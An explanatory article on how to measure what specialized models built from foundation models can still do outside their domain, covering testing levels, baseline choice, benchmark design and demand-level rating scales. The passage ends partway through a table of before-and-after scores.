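# Measuring what specialized models built on foundation models can still do outside their task

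## Why a specialist's score on its own task does not show how general it is

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models (2021)*, which introduced the term, says the training generally uses self-supervision at scale. In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in ordinary text. General chat assistants are built on foundation models, and so are many products meant for narrower uses, such as legal assistants and theorem provers.

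A company that sells a specialized model rarely trains it from scratch. Instead, it adapts a checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts) to a stated domain. The result is a specialist, and the checkpoint is its parent model. Tasks on the list of what the specialist is meant to do are in-domain, and all others are off-task.

Developers have several ways to make a specialist and often combine them. Continued pretraining continues the original next-word training on a large body of domain text, such as court opinions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example inputs paired with the outputs the developer wants. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains only some small added matrices. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a reward function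 scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. With a system prompt, the operator leaves the weights unchanged and places standing instructions before the user's text to set the service's role and limits.

Older narrow systems were built differently, so intuitions about them carry over badly to specialists built on foundation models. For example, a bank might train a small classifier from scratch to sort loan applicants into those likely and unlikely to repay. Its input is a fixed list of figures and its output is one of two labels. A user can't ask it for a poem, because there is no way to enter the request. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that an evaluator can define the whole input space of such a system, hold back some labelled cases from training and measure accuracy on them, knowing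 that the system will only ever work inside that space.

If the bank instead fine-tunes a language model for the same decision, the resulting system accepts any text and can return any text unless the developer restricts the output. Wang and colleagues still count it as a general-purpose model because fine-tuning modifies a working model and leaves in place the internal representation that supports other tasks. Their argument is based on how such systems are made, so how much of the original model's ability a particular specialist keeps still has to be measured.

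*Frontier AI Regulation (2023)* suggests that a regulator could tell foundation models from narrow ones by the breadth of their training data and their applicability to a wide range of tasks. A specialist made from a general language model inherits the first feature, whatever its developer did to it afterwards. The second has to be measured, using the specialist's off-task footprint, which is its levels of ability across a range of off-task tests at a stated elicitation effort. Elicitation is the work a tester does to get a model's best performance, through better prompts, worked examples, tools, repeated tries or a little further training. The definition includes the effort because one plain prompt per question will often understate what a model can do. "Footprint" is only a descriptive label; the terms used in the research literature are mostly forgetting, retention and generality.

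### Ability, tendency and permission

A shopping assistant that answers a request for a Python function with "I can only help with products" has given no evidence about whether it can write Python. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Permission is separate from both and covers what the operator's rules and the surrounding software let the system do. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models, makes a similar division. It has separate lists for capabilities, for propensities, and for "affordances" and other sources of risk, the last of which includes tool access and the level of human oversight. In practice, the three do not always match. For example, an operator may permit a service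 to give tax advice even though it does so badly, or forbid it to write code that it writes well.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference between capability and propensity a mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard model from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the test item and a the steepness of the curve. With a = 1, a system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that stands two units higher succeeds 88 percent of the time. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, both too much and too little can hurt, so each item has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u:

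P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

The factor A scales the peak to 1. In the paper's example, a system that likes red must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it pick the red pot. If the blue pot holds $200, the preference has to be strong. The system can count the money correctly in both cases.

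Among other propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measure ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one does not know or is unsure of. They used deliberately easy items so that ability would not limit the score and the tendency would show. A developer who trains a legal assistant to keep quiet outside the law reduces this tendency. The assistant may then score near zero on a chemistry test that marks silence as wrong, even though it still knows the chemistry. Measuring what a specialist can still do outside its task therefore requires items hard enough to separate levels of ability, and a set-up in which reluctance to answer does not decide the result. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations (2025)* distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. Consistently correct answers are evidence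 of both, but a refusal shows only that the model did not perform under those conditions.

### What an in-domain score leaves open

Suppose a legal assistant correctly answers 920 questions in a random sample of 1,000 about contracts. Its estimated accuracy on similar questions is 92 percent, with a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1000), or about 0.9 percentage points, so its true accuracy on them is probably between 90 and 94 percent. A sample a hundred times as large would cut the standard error to a tenth of that, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about the assistant's accuracy in chemistry or programming, because every question would still be about contracts.

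The gap is easy to quantify. Let p be the share of in-domain inputs in whatever mix of uses one cares about. Then

overall accuracy = p × in-domain accuracy + (1 − p) × off-task accuracy

and the test has pinned down only one of the two accuracies. With p = 0.1, a 92 percent in-domain score is compatible with any overall accuracy from 9.2 percent (every off-task answer wrong) to 99.2 percent (every one right). So imagine two legal assistants, both at 92 percent in-domain. One, the product of light LoRA fine-tuning, gets 70 percent on a general-knowledge test with four options per question. The other, after long training on statutes alone, gets 26 percent, a point above guessing. These figures are invented, but the two contract scores would give a buyer no means of telling which assistant was which.

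McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on one dataset of sentence pairs to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. On the dataset's own development questions, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The researchers then tested the copies' handling of grammar. On one part of this test, which included recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent. This is good evidence that near-identical scores can hide large differences. However, it is a poor guide to how large those differences are in current products, because BERT is tiny by present standards and the second test, which still concerns inference between sentences, is only just outside the domain.

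*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared dozens of specialists' scores on their new tasks with their performance on six unrelated benchmarks, which included general knowledge, instruction following and programming. The specialists were all trained from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, with varied settings, for mathematics, science questions or tool use. Some were trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and others by reinforcement learning (RL). At similar new-task accuracy, the RL models had kept their earlier performance almost unchanged, while the SFT models had lost a good deal of it. The gap was widest for the mathematics specialists.

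Shenfeld and colleagues could predict forgetting from in-domain inputs alone, although not from the score. They used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the specialist's output probabilities have moved from the parent's. For the language models, a quadratic function of this measure accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. A developer who has both models can therefore use it as a warning sign. An outsider who can only send questions to a commercial service will usually lack the probabilities. Even with them, the KL divergence measures change from the parent rather than how much ability remains.

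### When the domain itself is broad

Some domains lack the clear boundaries that the discussion so far has assumed. Translation is the obvious example. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that fully general translation of human quality would require knowledge of human motives, cultural references, sports and technical subjects, among other things. A system that could translate any page in a large library that well would have shown a lot of breadth within its own task. Legal work is somewhat similar, because a lawyer's assistant may have to calculate interest on a late payment or follow an engineer's testimony.

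A high in-domain score is therefore some evidence of generality, but there is disagreement about how much. By Bayes' rule, the score multiplies the odds that a specialist is general by the ratio between the chance that a general system would reach that score and the chance that a narrow one would. If the odds start even, and 60 percent of general systems but only 6 percent of narrow ones would reach 92 percent on the test, the odds become ten to one in favour of generality. If 50 percent of narrow systems would also reach it, the odds become only 1.2 to one, a probability of about 55 percent. Fine-tuning tends to push the odds towards the second figure, because its purpose is to make high in-domain scores reachable, whatever else the model can do.

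The content of the test also matters. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a method in which a language model rates each test item against written scales for several general abilities, so that evaluators can compare successes and failures with what the items required. An in-domain test rated this way can give information about the general abilities its items require, but not about others. For example, translating a chemistry textbook into French well doesn't show that a model can write software. Even the inference that the model knows the chemistry is a little uncertain, since it might translate a paragraph on thermodynamics correctly and still fail a question about it.

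The objection can only raise the estimate of how general a specialist is, so it cannot help show that a service is narrow. A poor in-domain score would not show this either, because a theorem prover that fails half its theorems may still write excellent emails. Evidence of narrowness has to come from off-task tests, and even those cover only a sample of the possible tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the set of tasks a foundation model could do before fine-tuning as "vast or even unbounded".

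### Who needs the measurement

For example, an analyst may have to check a company's claim that its service is a narrow tool. The company's own benchmark results will nearly always cover only tasks within the service's domain, so they don't show what else it can do.

A regulator may need the footprint to decide which rules apply. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, a category defined partly by "significant generality". Wang and colleagues argue that rules should generally depend on uses and consequences, and that regulators should use technical properties of models, including capability benchmarks, only as a last resort. Lawmakers who took that advice would have less need for footprints to classify models. They would still want to know which unplanned uses a service makes possible, and a footprint is evidence about that.

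Firms that deploy specialized models to customers are the first to see unplanned uses, such as customers getting shopping and restaurant chatbots to write code, but are often poorly placed to predict them. Wang and colleagues note that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built it, and that the developer may not know how or for what purpose others will fine-tune it. As a result, the finished model may never have been tested outside its task.

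### Drexler's bounded services

In a 2019 report written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argued against the assumption that very capable AI must take the form of one general agent that improves itself. He proposed comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which broad ability, eventually beyond human level, comes from a growing collection of task-focused services, including one that develops new services. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, he said that "comprehensive" in CAIS takes the place of "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). The collection as a whole would be general, even though each service in it would have a bounded job.

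Drexler used "bounded" to mean limits on a system's purpose, its scope of action, the resources it gets and the side effects its makers permit, not limits on its knowledge. His main example was again translation. A translator may need to know about almost everything, but its function is to turn one string of text into another. He expected training to keep it to that function, arguing that if developers optimise a translation system for both quality and efficiency, its computation will go solely into applying what it knows to translation.

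A service built on a general model fits this picture poorly, because its developer may never apply that pressure. Adding a LoRA module or writing a system prompt leaves the parent model's weights unchanged, and nothing in the process rewards removing any off-task abilities they support. Describing the task as text in, text out also rules out little, since the description fits both translation and programming. Drexler thought stable products built for specific purposes had the advantage that developers could test them extensively before release, but such testing is harder when the input can be any written text. None of this refutes his proposal, which allowed for broad knowledge from the start. But when a translation service consists of a general chat model and a paragraph of instructions, "bounded" describes what the service tends to do and what its operator permits, and the service may be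 able to do much more.

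## Deciding what to test and what to compare it with

Anyone testing such a translation service must first decide whether to test the service as customers use it, the chat model underneath it, or that model after a little further training. The results may differ widely without any of them being wrong, because each test measures something different.

### Three levels of testing

In a service test, the tester needs only an ordinary account and uses the product as a customer would, with its system prompt, filters, tools and usage limits in place. The result shows what users can get from the product today, which is what a firm worried about unplanned uses wants to know.

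A bare-model test removes this wrapping and questions the specialist's model directly. It shows what the model can still do after the developer's training, and therefore what another operator could offer with a different prompt. The tester needs either the weights or a special interface that omits the system prompt and turns off the filters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes switching off the filters as black-box access, meaning that the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs but doesn't look inside the model. A company can therefore allow a bare-model test without handing over its weights.

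In a further-training test, the tester may also train the model on a stated amount of data, such as 100 examples, before asking the questions. This shows which abilities someone could restore to the specialist with little fine-tuning. The test requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning interface. Charnock and colleagues expect fine-tuning to give a more reliable upper bound on capability, and consider it especially valuable for models that users can modify themselves. The amount has to be stated because enough training would teach the model chemistry, and the test would no longer measure what it had retained.

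As an invented example, suppose a legal assistant scores 3 percent on a four-option chemistry test when tested as a service, because it refuses nearly every question. Without its prompt and filters, the model scores 48 percent, and after training on 100 chemistry questions it scores 63 percent. Saying that the assistant can't do chemistry would fairly describe the product on sale, but it would be badly wrong about the model.

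### What an outsider can conclude

Many testers have access only to the public interface. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, since the system's own answers accurately reflect how it would behave in practice. If a shopping assistant writes a working Python function on request, its users can get Python from it. Success is slightly weaker evidence about the underlying model, because another part of the service may have produced the answer, as when a calculator does a sum.

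A failure supports a much weaker conclusion than a success. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards on a commercial product can hide what the model can do, and that rate limits may keep the sample too small for a statistically significant result. With 50 questions and a score near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. With 1,000 questions it is about 3, but a service that allows 50 questions a day would need 20 days to answer them, and the company might replace the model in the meantime. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds that anomalous failures are hard to find from outside, and that many current evaluation techniques require access to the model's weights or internal activity, or the ability to fine-tune it.

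An outsider can therefore report that the service answered 12 of 200 chemistry questions correctly on given dates, but not that the model has lost its ability in chemistry. Seeing the system prompt would help, because, as Charnock and colleagues note, it may let an evaluator tell whether a failure to answer comes from inability or from a constraint in the prompt. They place access to the system prompt in the lowest of their three tiers of disclosure.

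### What counts as changing the model

Testing a bare model requires knowing where the model ends and its wrapping begins. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) drew a boundary for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, to address when a modified model should count as a new one under the AI Act. Their answer is their own opinion, not the Commission's.

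On their account, better prompts, tools, scaffolding (software that structures the model's reasoning, sometimes across several copies of it) and different ways of sampling answers do not directly modify the model, although they may improve its results. Four kinds of alteration do:

- fine-tuning;
- unlearning, which removes information from the model;
- pruning, which cuts parts of the network away;
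- quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision.

Some cases are hard to classify. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations as a change to the model's input, not to the model. They list prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors and leaves the original weights fixed, under fine-tuning. They list steering, in which an operator adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, under sampling methods. Classifying steering this way is debatable, because it changes the computation inside the model even though the weights stay the same.

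Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler rule in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. The model consists of the system's trained parameters and the architecture that uses them. By this rule, a LoRA module belongs to the model, while a system prompt, a retrieval database and the temperature setting (which controls how random word choice is) do not. Filters belong only if they contain trained parameters. By contrast, Sun and colleagues report that Hacker and Holweg (2025) count system prompts and retrieval as modifications, though insubstantial ones, and jailbreaking as a substantial one.

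A model's score can change even when the model itself is not modified. In a companion report for the JRC, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue that interfaces and tools affect how well a model performs, and so how general it appears. Web search lets it find information it would otherwise lack, and a calculator makes up for weak arithmetic. They suggest that policymakers fix the set of components a model may use during assessment. The two reports, which have the same four authors, are compatible because a calculator can raise an arithmetic score without changing the model's weights. The tester should list every component present and give the specialist and the comparison model the same ones.

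Pacchiardi and colleagues expect pruning and quantisation to degrade performance in most cases. If a company fine-tunes a model for law and then quantises it to save money, comparing it with the full-precision parent will mix the effects of fine-tuning and quantisation. Quantising the parent in the same way before the comparison separates the two effects.

### Drawing the domain line

Testers need a list of the model's tasks before they can say what is off-task. For a contract assistant, the list might include drafting clauses, summarising agreements, flagging missing terms and answering questions about contract law. The tester should write it before seeing any results, which could tempt them to reclassify an awkward item. The obvious source is the company's product description. It also helps to know which subjects the fine-tuning data covered, which Charnock and colleagues again place in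 their lowest tier of disclosure. If the developer mixed programming examples into the legal data, programming is still off-task, but a good score on it may reflect the new training as well as what the parent model could already do.

The remaining tasks differ in how far they are from the model's domain. For a contract assistant, tax questions are near off-task because they share much of the vocabulary and rule-based reasoning of contract work, while chemistry and programming are far off-task. Good answers on tax may come from the legal training, so they are weak evidence that the model has kept its parent's breadth. Legal training is unlikely to explain good answers on chemistry, so those are stronger evidence. The two groups need separate scores, because if fine-tuning raises one by six points and lowers the other by six, an equally weighted average will show no change.

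Material that is unfamiliar to a model can still be part of its task. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on 23,905 machine-written question-and-answer pairs about German statutes. They then tested it on court decisions and other legal documents from the web, which they describe as completely out-of-distribution. Its score on open questions about these documents rose from 38.7 to 54.5 percent. The documents were much messier than the statutes, but the gain is still in-domain because they were legal documents too.

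Whether a test counts as in-domain or off-task also depends on the product. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, includes questions on American law. These are in-domain for a general legal assistant, so a tester should remove them before using the assistant's MMLU average as an off-task score. For an assistant sold for work on German statutes, the same questions are near off-task.

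Testers should measure shared skills, such as reading and arithmetic, separately from skills inside or outside the task, and look at those results first. A contract assistant has to read closely and sometimes calculate interest, so finding that it can still do both is little evidence of breadth. But losing these skills would lower almost every other score, because a model that misreads questions will get chemistry questions wrong even when it knows the chemistry.

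Burden and colleagues propose judging generality on four broad abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Contract work draws on all four, so a model specialized for it might show every one of them on legal material alone. Tests of these abilities are therefore evidence of breadth only if they also include content from outside the model's task.

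### Choosing the comparison model

The natural comparison for a specialized model is with its exact parent. If the tester gives both models the same questions under the same conditions, the difference between their scores estimates the effect of the developer's changes. Bashir and colleagues made this comparison using instruction-tuned parents, which have had further training in following requests. They call these parents "base" models, although that term often means a raw pretrained checkpoint, which has learned only to continue text.

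The distinction matters because Google also publishes results for the raw Gemma 3 12B. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives it 74.5 percent on MMLU. The German-law specialist, at 71.0 percent, looks quite different depending on the comparison:

| Comparison point | MMLU score (%) | Specialist's difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained Gemma 3 12B (Google's figure) | 74.5 | −3.5 |
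| Exact parent, instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B | 71.6 | −0.6 |
| Guessing among four options | 25.0 | +46.0 |

The legal training appears to have lowered the score by 3.5 points when the model is compared with the raw model, but by only 0.6 when it is compared with its parent, a difference Bashir and colleagues regard as measurement noise. The other 2.9 points were already missing before the model saw any of the new legal data, so the specialization cannot account for them. They may be due to instruction tuning, Google's different test set-up, or both.

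The error can also run the other way. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared language models with the checkpoints they started from, question by question, on 12 public benchmarks. Instruction tuning alone caused low to moderate losses overall, the largest in culture and knowledge, but it also produced substantial gains in mathematics. Suppose a raw model solves 70 percent of a set of mathematics problems, instruction tuning raises this to 90, and legal fine-tuning lowers it to 80. The raw model would again be the wrong baseline, because comparing against it would show a gain of 10 points when legal fine-tuning had caused a loss of 10.

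Harmon and colleagues think the gains probably reflect better access to knowledge already in the model, because raw models often need carefully written prompts. In their tests, they gave raw models a few worked examples to show the answer format. A tester who skips this step may underrate the raw model and therefore miss a real loss in the specialized model.

Sometimes the raw model is the specialized model's exact parent. Harmon and colleagues, for example, studied Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers made by continuing to pretrain a general raw model on code. Comparing the two models is straightforward as long as neither has had instruction tuning. If a developer trains a raw model on legal material and ordinary instructions together, the difference from the parent reflects both kinds of training. The best control would be a second copy of the raw model trained on the ordinary instructions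 alone. Few outsiders can make one, but the original developer's instruction-tuned version is a rough substitute.

The specialist can be compared with a narrow model trained from scratch on the same task, as well as with its parent. The comparison with the parent shows how much ability the specialist has lost. The narrow model's score shows how much off-task ability the task's training data would produce without a foundation model. Suppose that on a four-option test the parent gets 70 percent, the specialist 50 and the narrow model 27. The specialist has lost 20 points but is still far broader than the narrow model. The comparison with a narrow model is more useful for judging a claim that a service is a narrow tool, but a suitable model seldom exists, and training one costs money. Some narrow systems, such as the bank's loan classifier, cannot be given the test at all.

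Every comparison on a multiple-choice test should include the score expected from guessing, which is easy to calculate. It is 25 percent with four options and 50 percent with two, which is one reason Burden and colleagues warn against comparing raw accuracies across benchmarks. The guessing score also shows how much the parent had to lose. Bashir and colleagues fine-tuned a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose score on school science questions translated into German fell from 40.2 to 38.5 percent. Nearly all these questions have four options, so the parent was only about 15 points above guessing, and the 1.7-point drop is about a ninth of that margin. If the parent scores close to 25 percent on such a test, the test cannot reveal a loss and the tester needs an easier one.

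Outside evaluators often don't know which checkpoint a specialized model was built from. They can ask the company, or use a public model of similar size and date as a stand-in, provided they label it as one. If the specialized model scores 60 percent and the stand-in scores 70, specialization appears to have lowered the score by 10 points, even though the original checkpoint may also have scored 60.

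## Choosing tests broad enough to show what remains

Researchers who want to know whether fine-tuning has damaged a model often run a few well-known multiple-choice tests on it and on its parent. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level. ARC has science questions written for American schoolchildren, in an easy and a challenge version. In HellaSwag, the model reads the start of a short description, often of an everyday activity such as washing a car, and must choose the ending that makes the most sense. Nearly all the questions in these tests have four options.

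Testers usually run these tests through a standard program such as lm-eval-harness, which gives every model the same questions in the same format. For tests like these, the harness normally calculates the probability that the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable option as the answer. The model doesn't have to write anything, which is convenient for testing specialists that may no longer write ordinary answers. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained small language models to output only the four-digit code of the document that answers a query. In ordinary use, such a model might respond to a chemistry question with a code, but the harness can still check whether it gives the right option the highest probability.

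The drawback is that a model can score well without showing that it can write a sentence. The three tests also leave out programming, detailed instructions, tools, long tasks and, in their original versions, every language except English. Someone testing a contract assistant could cover these with items such as the following:

| Ability | Example item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write a function that sorts a list of dates | Run the code on hidden cases |
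| Following instructions | Describe a volcano in exactly three sentences without using the word "lava" | Check each condition by program |
| Tool use | Find tomorrow's weather in Lima with the search function provided | Check the calls and the final answer |
| Long tasks | Find and repair a fault in a program spread over 30 files | Check whether the repaired program works |
| Other languages | Answer the same science questions in Polish and Swahili | Compare with the English score |

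Long tasks should have their own tests because small losses in per-step accuracy compound. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A parent model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 0.95^20, or 36 percent, of such tasks, while a specialist that gets each step right 93 percent of the time completes 23 percent. A test of single steps would therefore show a loss of 2 points, compared with about 12 on the full task.

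### How ADeLe rates questions

Adding more tests doesn't make their scores comparable, because one test may have harder questions than another. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the same model can score above 90 percent on one reasoning test and below 15 percent on a more demanding one. The method it summarises (annotated demand levels) accounts for difficulty by rating how much of each ability each question requires. It then expresses the model's ability on the same scale.

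*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of natural sciences, applied sciences (including law and medicine), formal sciences, social sciences and humanities, and everyday life. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it.

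Each scale runs from 0, where the question doesn't need the ability, to 5 or above. A rubric describes each level with three example questions. For example, a children's puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The time scale measures a task's length separately from its difficulty. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions, all of which must be correct. A model that gets 95 percent of additions right will pass only about 60 percent of such exercises, even though they require no more arithmetic skill than a single addition. A separate figure gives the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75 percent for a question with four options.

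GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, rated the questions because paying people for almost 290,000 judgements would have been very expensive. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on levels. Their agreed levels correlated with GPT-4o's ratings at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale, with an average of 0.86.

### Reading an ability off the curve

To measure one ability, the tester runs the model on the whole battery and sorts the questions by their level on that ability's scale. The tester drops every question rated higher on any other scale than on this one. Otherwise, a question that needs level 2 chemistry and level 5 mathematics would make the model's chemistry look worse than it is. The tester then plots the share of correct answers against the demand level, fits a falling S-shaped (logistic) curve, and takes the level where the curve crosses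 50 percent as the model's ability.

Here are invented results for a parent and a specialist on one such scale:

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's success rate | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Specialist's success rate | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The parent passes 50 percent somewhere between levels 3 and 4. A straight line between those two points gives

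ability = 3 + (0.68 − 0.50) / (0.68 − 0.38) = 3.6

and a logistic curve fitted to all five points gives almost the same answer. For the specialist, the straight line gives 2 + (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.48), or about 2.9. Even with an ability of 3.6, the parent fails about a third of the questions at level 3.

The same figures show how much the choice of questions affects a plain accuracy score. On a test split equally between level 1 and level 2 questions, the parent gets 93.5 percent and the specialist 87.5, a loss of 6 points. On a test of level 3 and level 4 questions, the same two models get 53 and 34 percent, a loss of 19 points.

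In the study's example, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, got 62 percent of the natural-science questions right and had an ability score of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues had dropped questions dominated by other demands, which left 3,785 of the original 16,108. They point out that repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would lower the average accuracy to below 40 percent, but the ability score would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

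The estimate depends slightly on how the tester fits the curve. Zhou and colleagues gave most levels equal weight, gave less weight to levels with fewer than 100 questions, and added an artificial point of zero success at level 20 that carried half the total weight. If a tester uses different settings for the parent and the specialist, the two estimates may differ even when the models' abilities don't.

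### How well the ratings predict success

If the ratings accurately describe what questions demand, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models by training a separate statistical predictor for each one. They scored each predictor by AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. A predictor that uses only the model's average accuracy scores 0.5.

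The predictors averaged 0.84 on questions from tasks they had been trained on, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A rival predictor, a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions, did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new tasks and 0.69 on new benchmarks. The advantage on unfamiliar material is good evidence that the scales capture something general, though at 0.75 the predictors still make many mistakes about individual questions.

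Microsoft's summary gives the predictive accuracy as about 88 percent for models such as GPT-4o. This figure probably comes from the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which does not mean that 88 percent of predictions were correct. Burden and colleagues, who recommend the method to European policymakers, write that it routinely reaches an AUROC of 0.85 or higher. In the 2025 results, however, it reached that level for only five of the 15 models on familiar tasks, only for GPT-4o on new tasks, and for none on new benchmarks.

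None of the 15 models was built for a single field such as law. A specialized model may have an unusually uneven profile, for example level 5 knowledge of statutes and level 2 knowledge of chemistry, so the predictions may not work as well for it. Fine-tuning also makes the parent model's predictor unreliable for the specialized model, so testers have to run the battery on it directly. ADeLe-Light, a smaller version of the battery made mostly by removing questions with redundant ratings, gave nearly the same profiles for all 15 models and would reduce the testing needed.

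### Where the battery is thin

Using a language model, GPT-4o, to do the rating is an obvious weakness. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, so a misunderstanding could affect both its ratings and its answers. The ratings can't be checked against a correct level, because people disagree about them too. These errors matter less when comparing a specialist with its parent than when claiming that either has reached a particular level, because both models face the same questions with the same ratings.

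Claims of the second kind need human norms, which are hardest to get for the most difficult questions. Burden and colleagues suggest calibrating the scale so that one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, one in a hundred a level 2 question, and so on. At level 5, a tester would need about 100,000 people to expect a single correct answer. For the hardest questions, they suggest extrapolating from the middle of the scale or recruiting experts. Either method would give a rough figure without measuring what the general population can do at that level.

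The battery also has very few good questions at level 5 and above, and only about 300 that test the understanding of other minds. It has only text questions, and few of them resemble an agent's work, such as adapting a plan as circumstances change. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* lists the questions by task, and about a third come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. No task on the list requires a model to write a working program.

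As with MMLU, someone testing a legal assistant would set aside the law questions, including the 362 from MMLU-Pro. The 910 questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, are a borderline case because they test reading and reasoning and require no legal knowledge. Scoring them separately avoids having to decide whether to exclude them.

Testers can also use the rating method to check other test suites. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil-service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also depended considerably on several other abilities, while some tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Rating a planned suite lets a tester find such problems before running either model.

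### Four abilities out of fourteen

Burden and colleagues chose the four broad abilities named in the previous section from a list of 14 inspired by research on human and artificial intelligence. They propose measuring the four with the matching ADeLe scales. The last column of the table below gives invented examples for testing a contract assistant outside its domain.

| Ability | Meaning | Off-task example |
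|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | Finding items that meet given criteria in a stream of information | Pick out every reading above 40 °C in a laboratory log |
| Comprehension and expression | Extracting meaning from language and putting ideas into words | Retell a short story from another character's point of view |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Generalising from examples, instructions or demonstrations | Work out a rule of an invented language from six sentences |
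| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Using numerical and logical information to infer something new | Calculate how much paint a room needs |

Ten abilities are left out: memory, planning, communication, emotion and self-control, understanding other minds, judging one's own confidence, navigation, vision, hearing, and physical interaction. Leaving out the last three is reasonable for a service that handles only text. Leaving out planning is more serious, because a specialized model that has lost it may fail at long tasks while still answering short questions as well as before. Burden and colleagues describe the four as a minimum set and accept that other selections would be defensible.

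The selection also leaves out ADeLe's five knowledge scales, which is a poor choice for measuring what a specialist has kept. In Harmon and colleagues' comparisons, models lost the most in culture and knowledge after instruction tuning. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason step by step raised their logical and quantitative abilities. If knowledge and reasoning can change separately, the tester needs to measure both. Leaving out knowledge makes some sense when deciding whether a model is general, since a model can reason well about a subject after reading a page on it.

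Lost knowledge could still lower the four scores indirectly. A level 3 reasoning question may need level 2 chemistry and would stay in the test under the rule for dropping questions. If the model has lost that chemistry, its reasoning score would drop, and the tester might wrongly conclude that its reasoning got worse.

### Ceilings, floors and leaked questions

A test that is too easy hides losses. Using the capability formula from the first section with a = 1, a parent whose ability is 4 units above a question's difficulty answers correctly 98 percent of the time. If fine-tuning lowers its ability by 1 unit, the success rate falls only to 95 percent. If the parent's ability had instead equaled the question's difficulty, the same loss would have lowered the rate from 50 to 27 percent. Burden and colleagues note that wrongly marked questions make the problem worse because they can keep even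 a perfect model below 100 percent.

A test that is too hard also hides losses. Gollapudi and colleagues used two tests, each with four answer options per question, to check how much general ability two small models kept after training to output document codes.

| Model | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) | HellaSwag before (%) | HellaSwag after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.2 | 33.6 | 47.3 | 38.3 |
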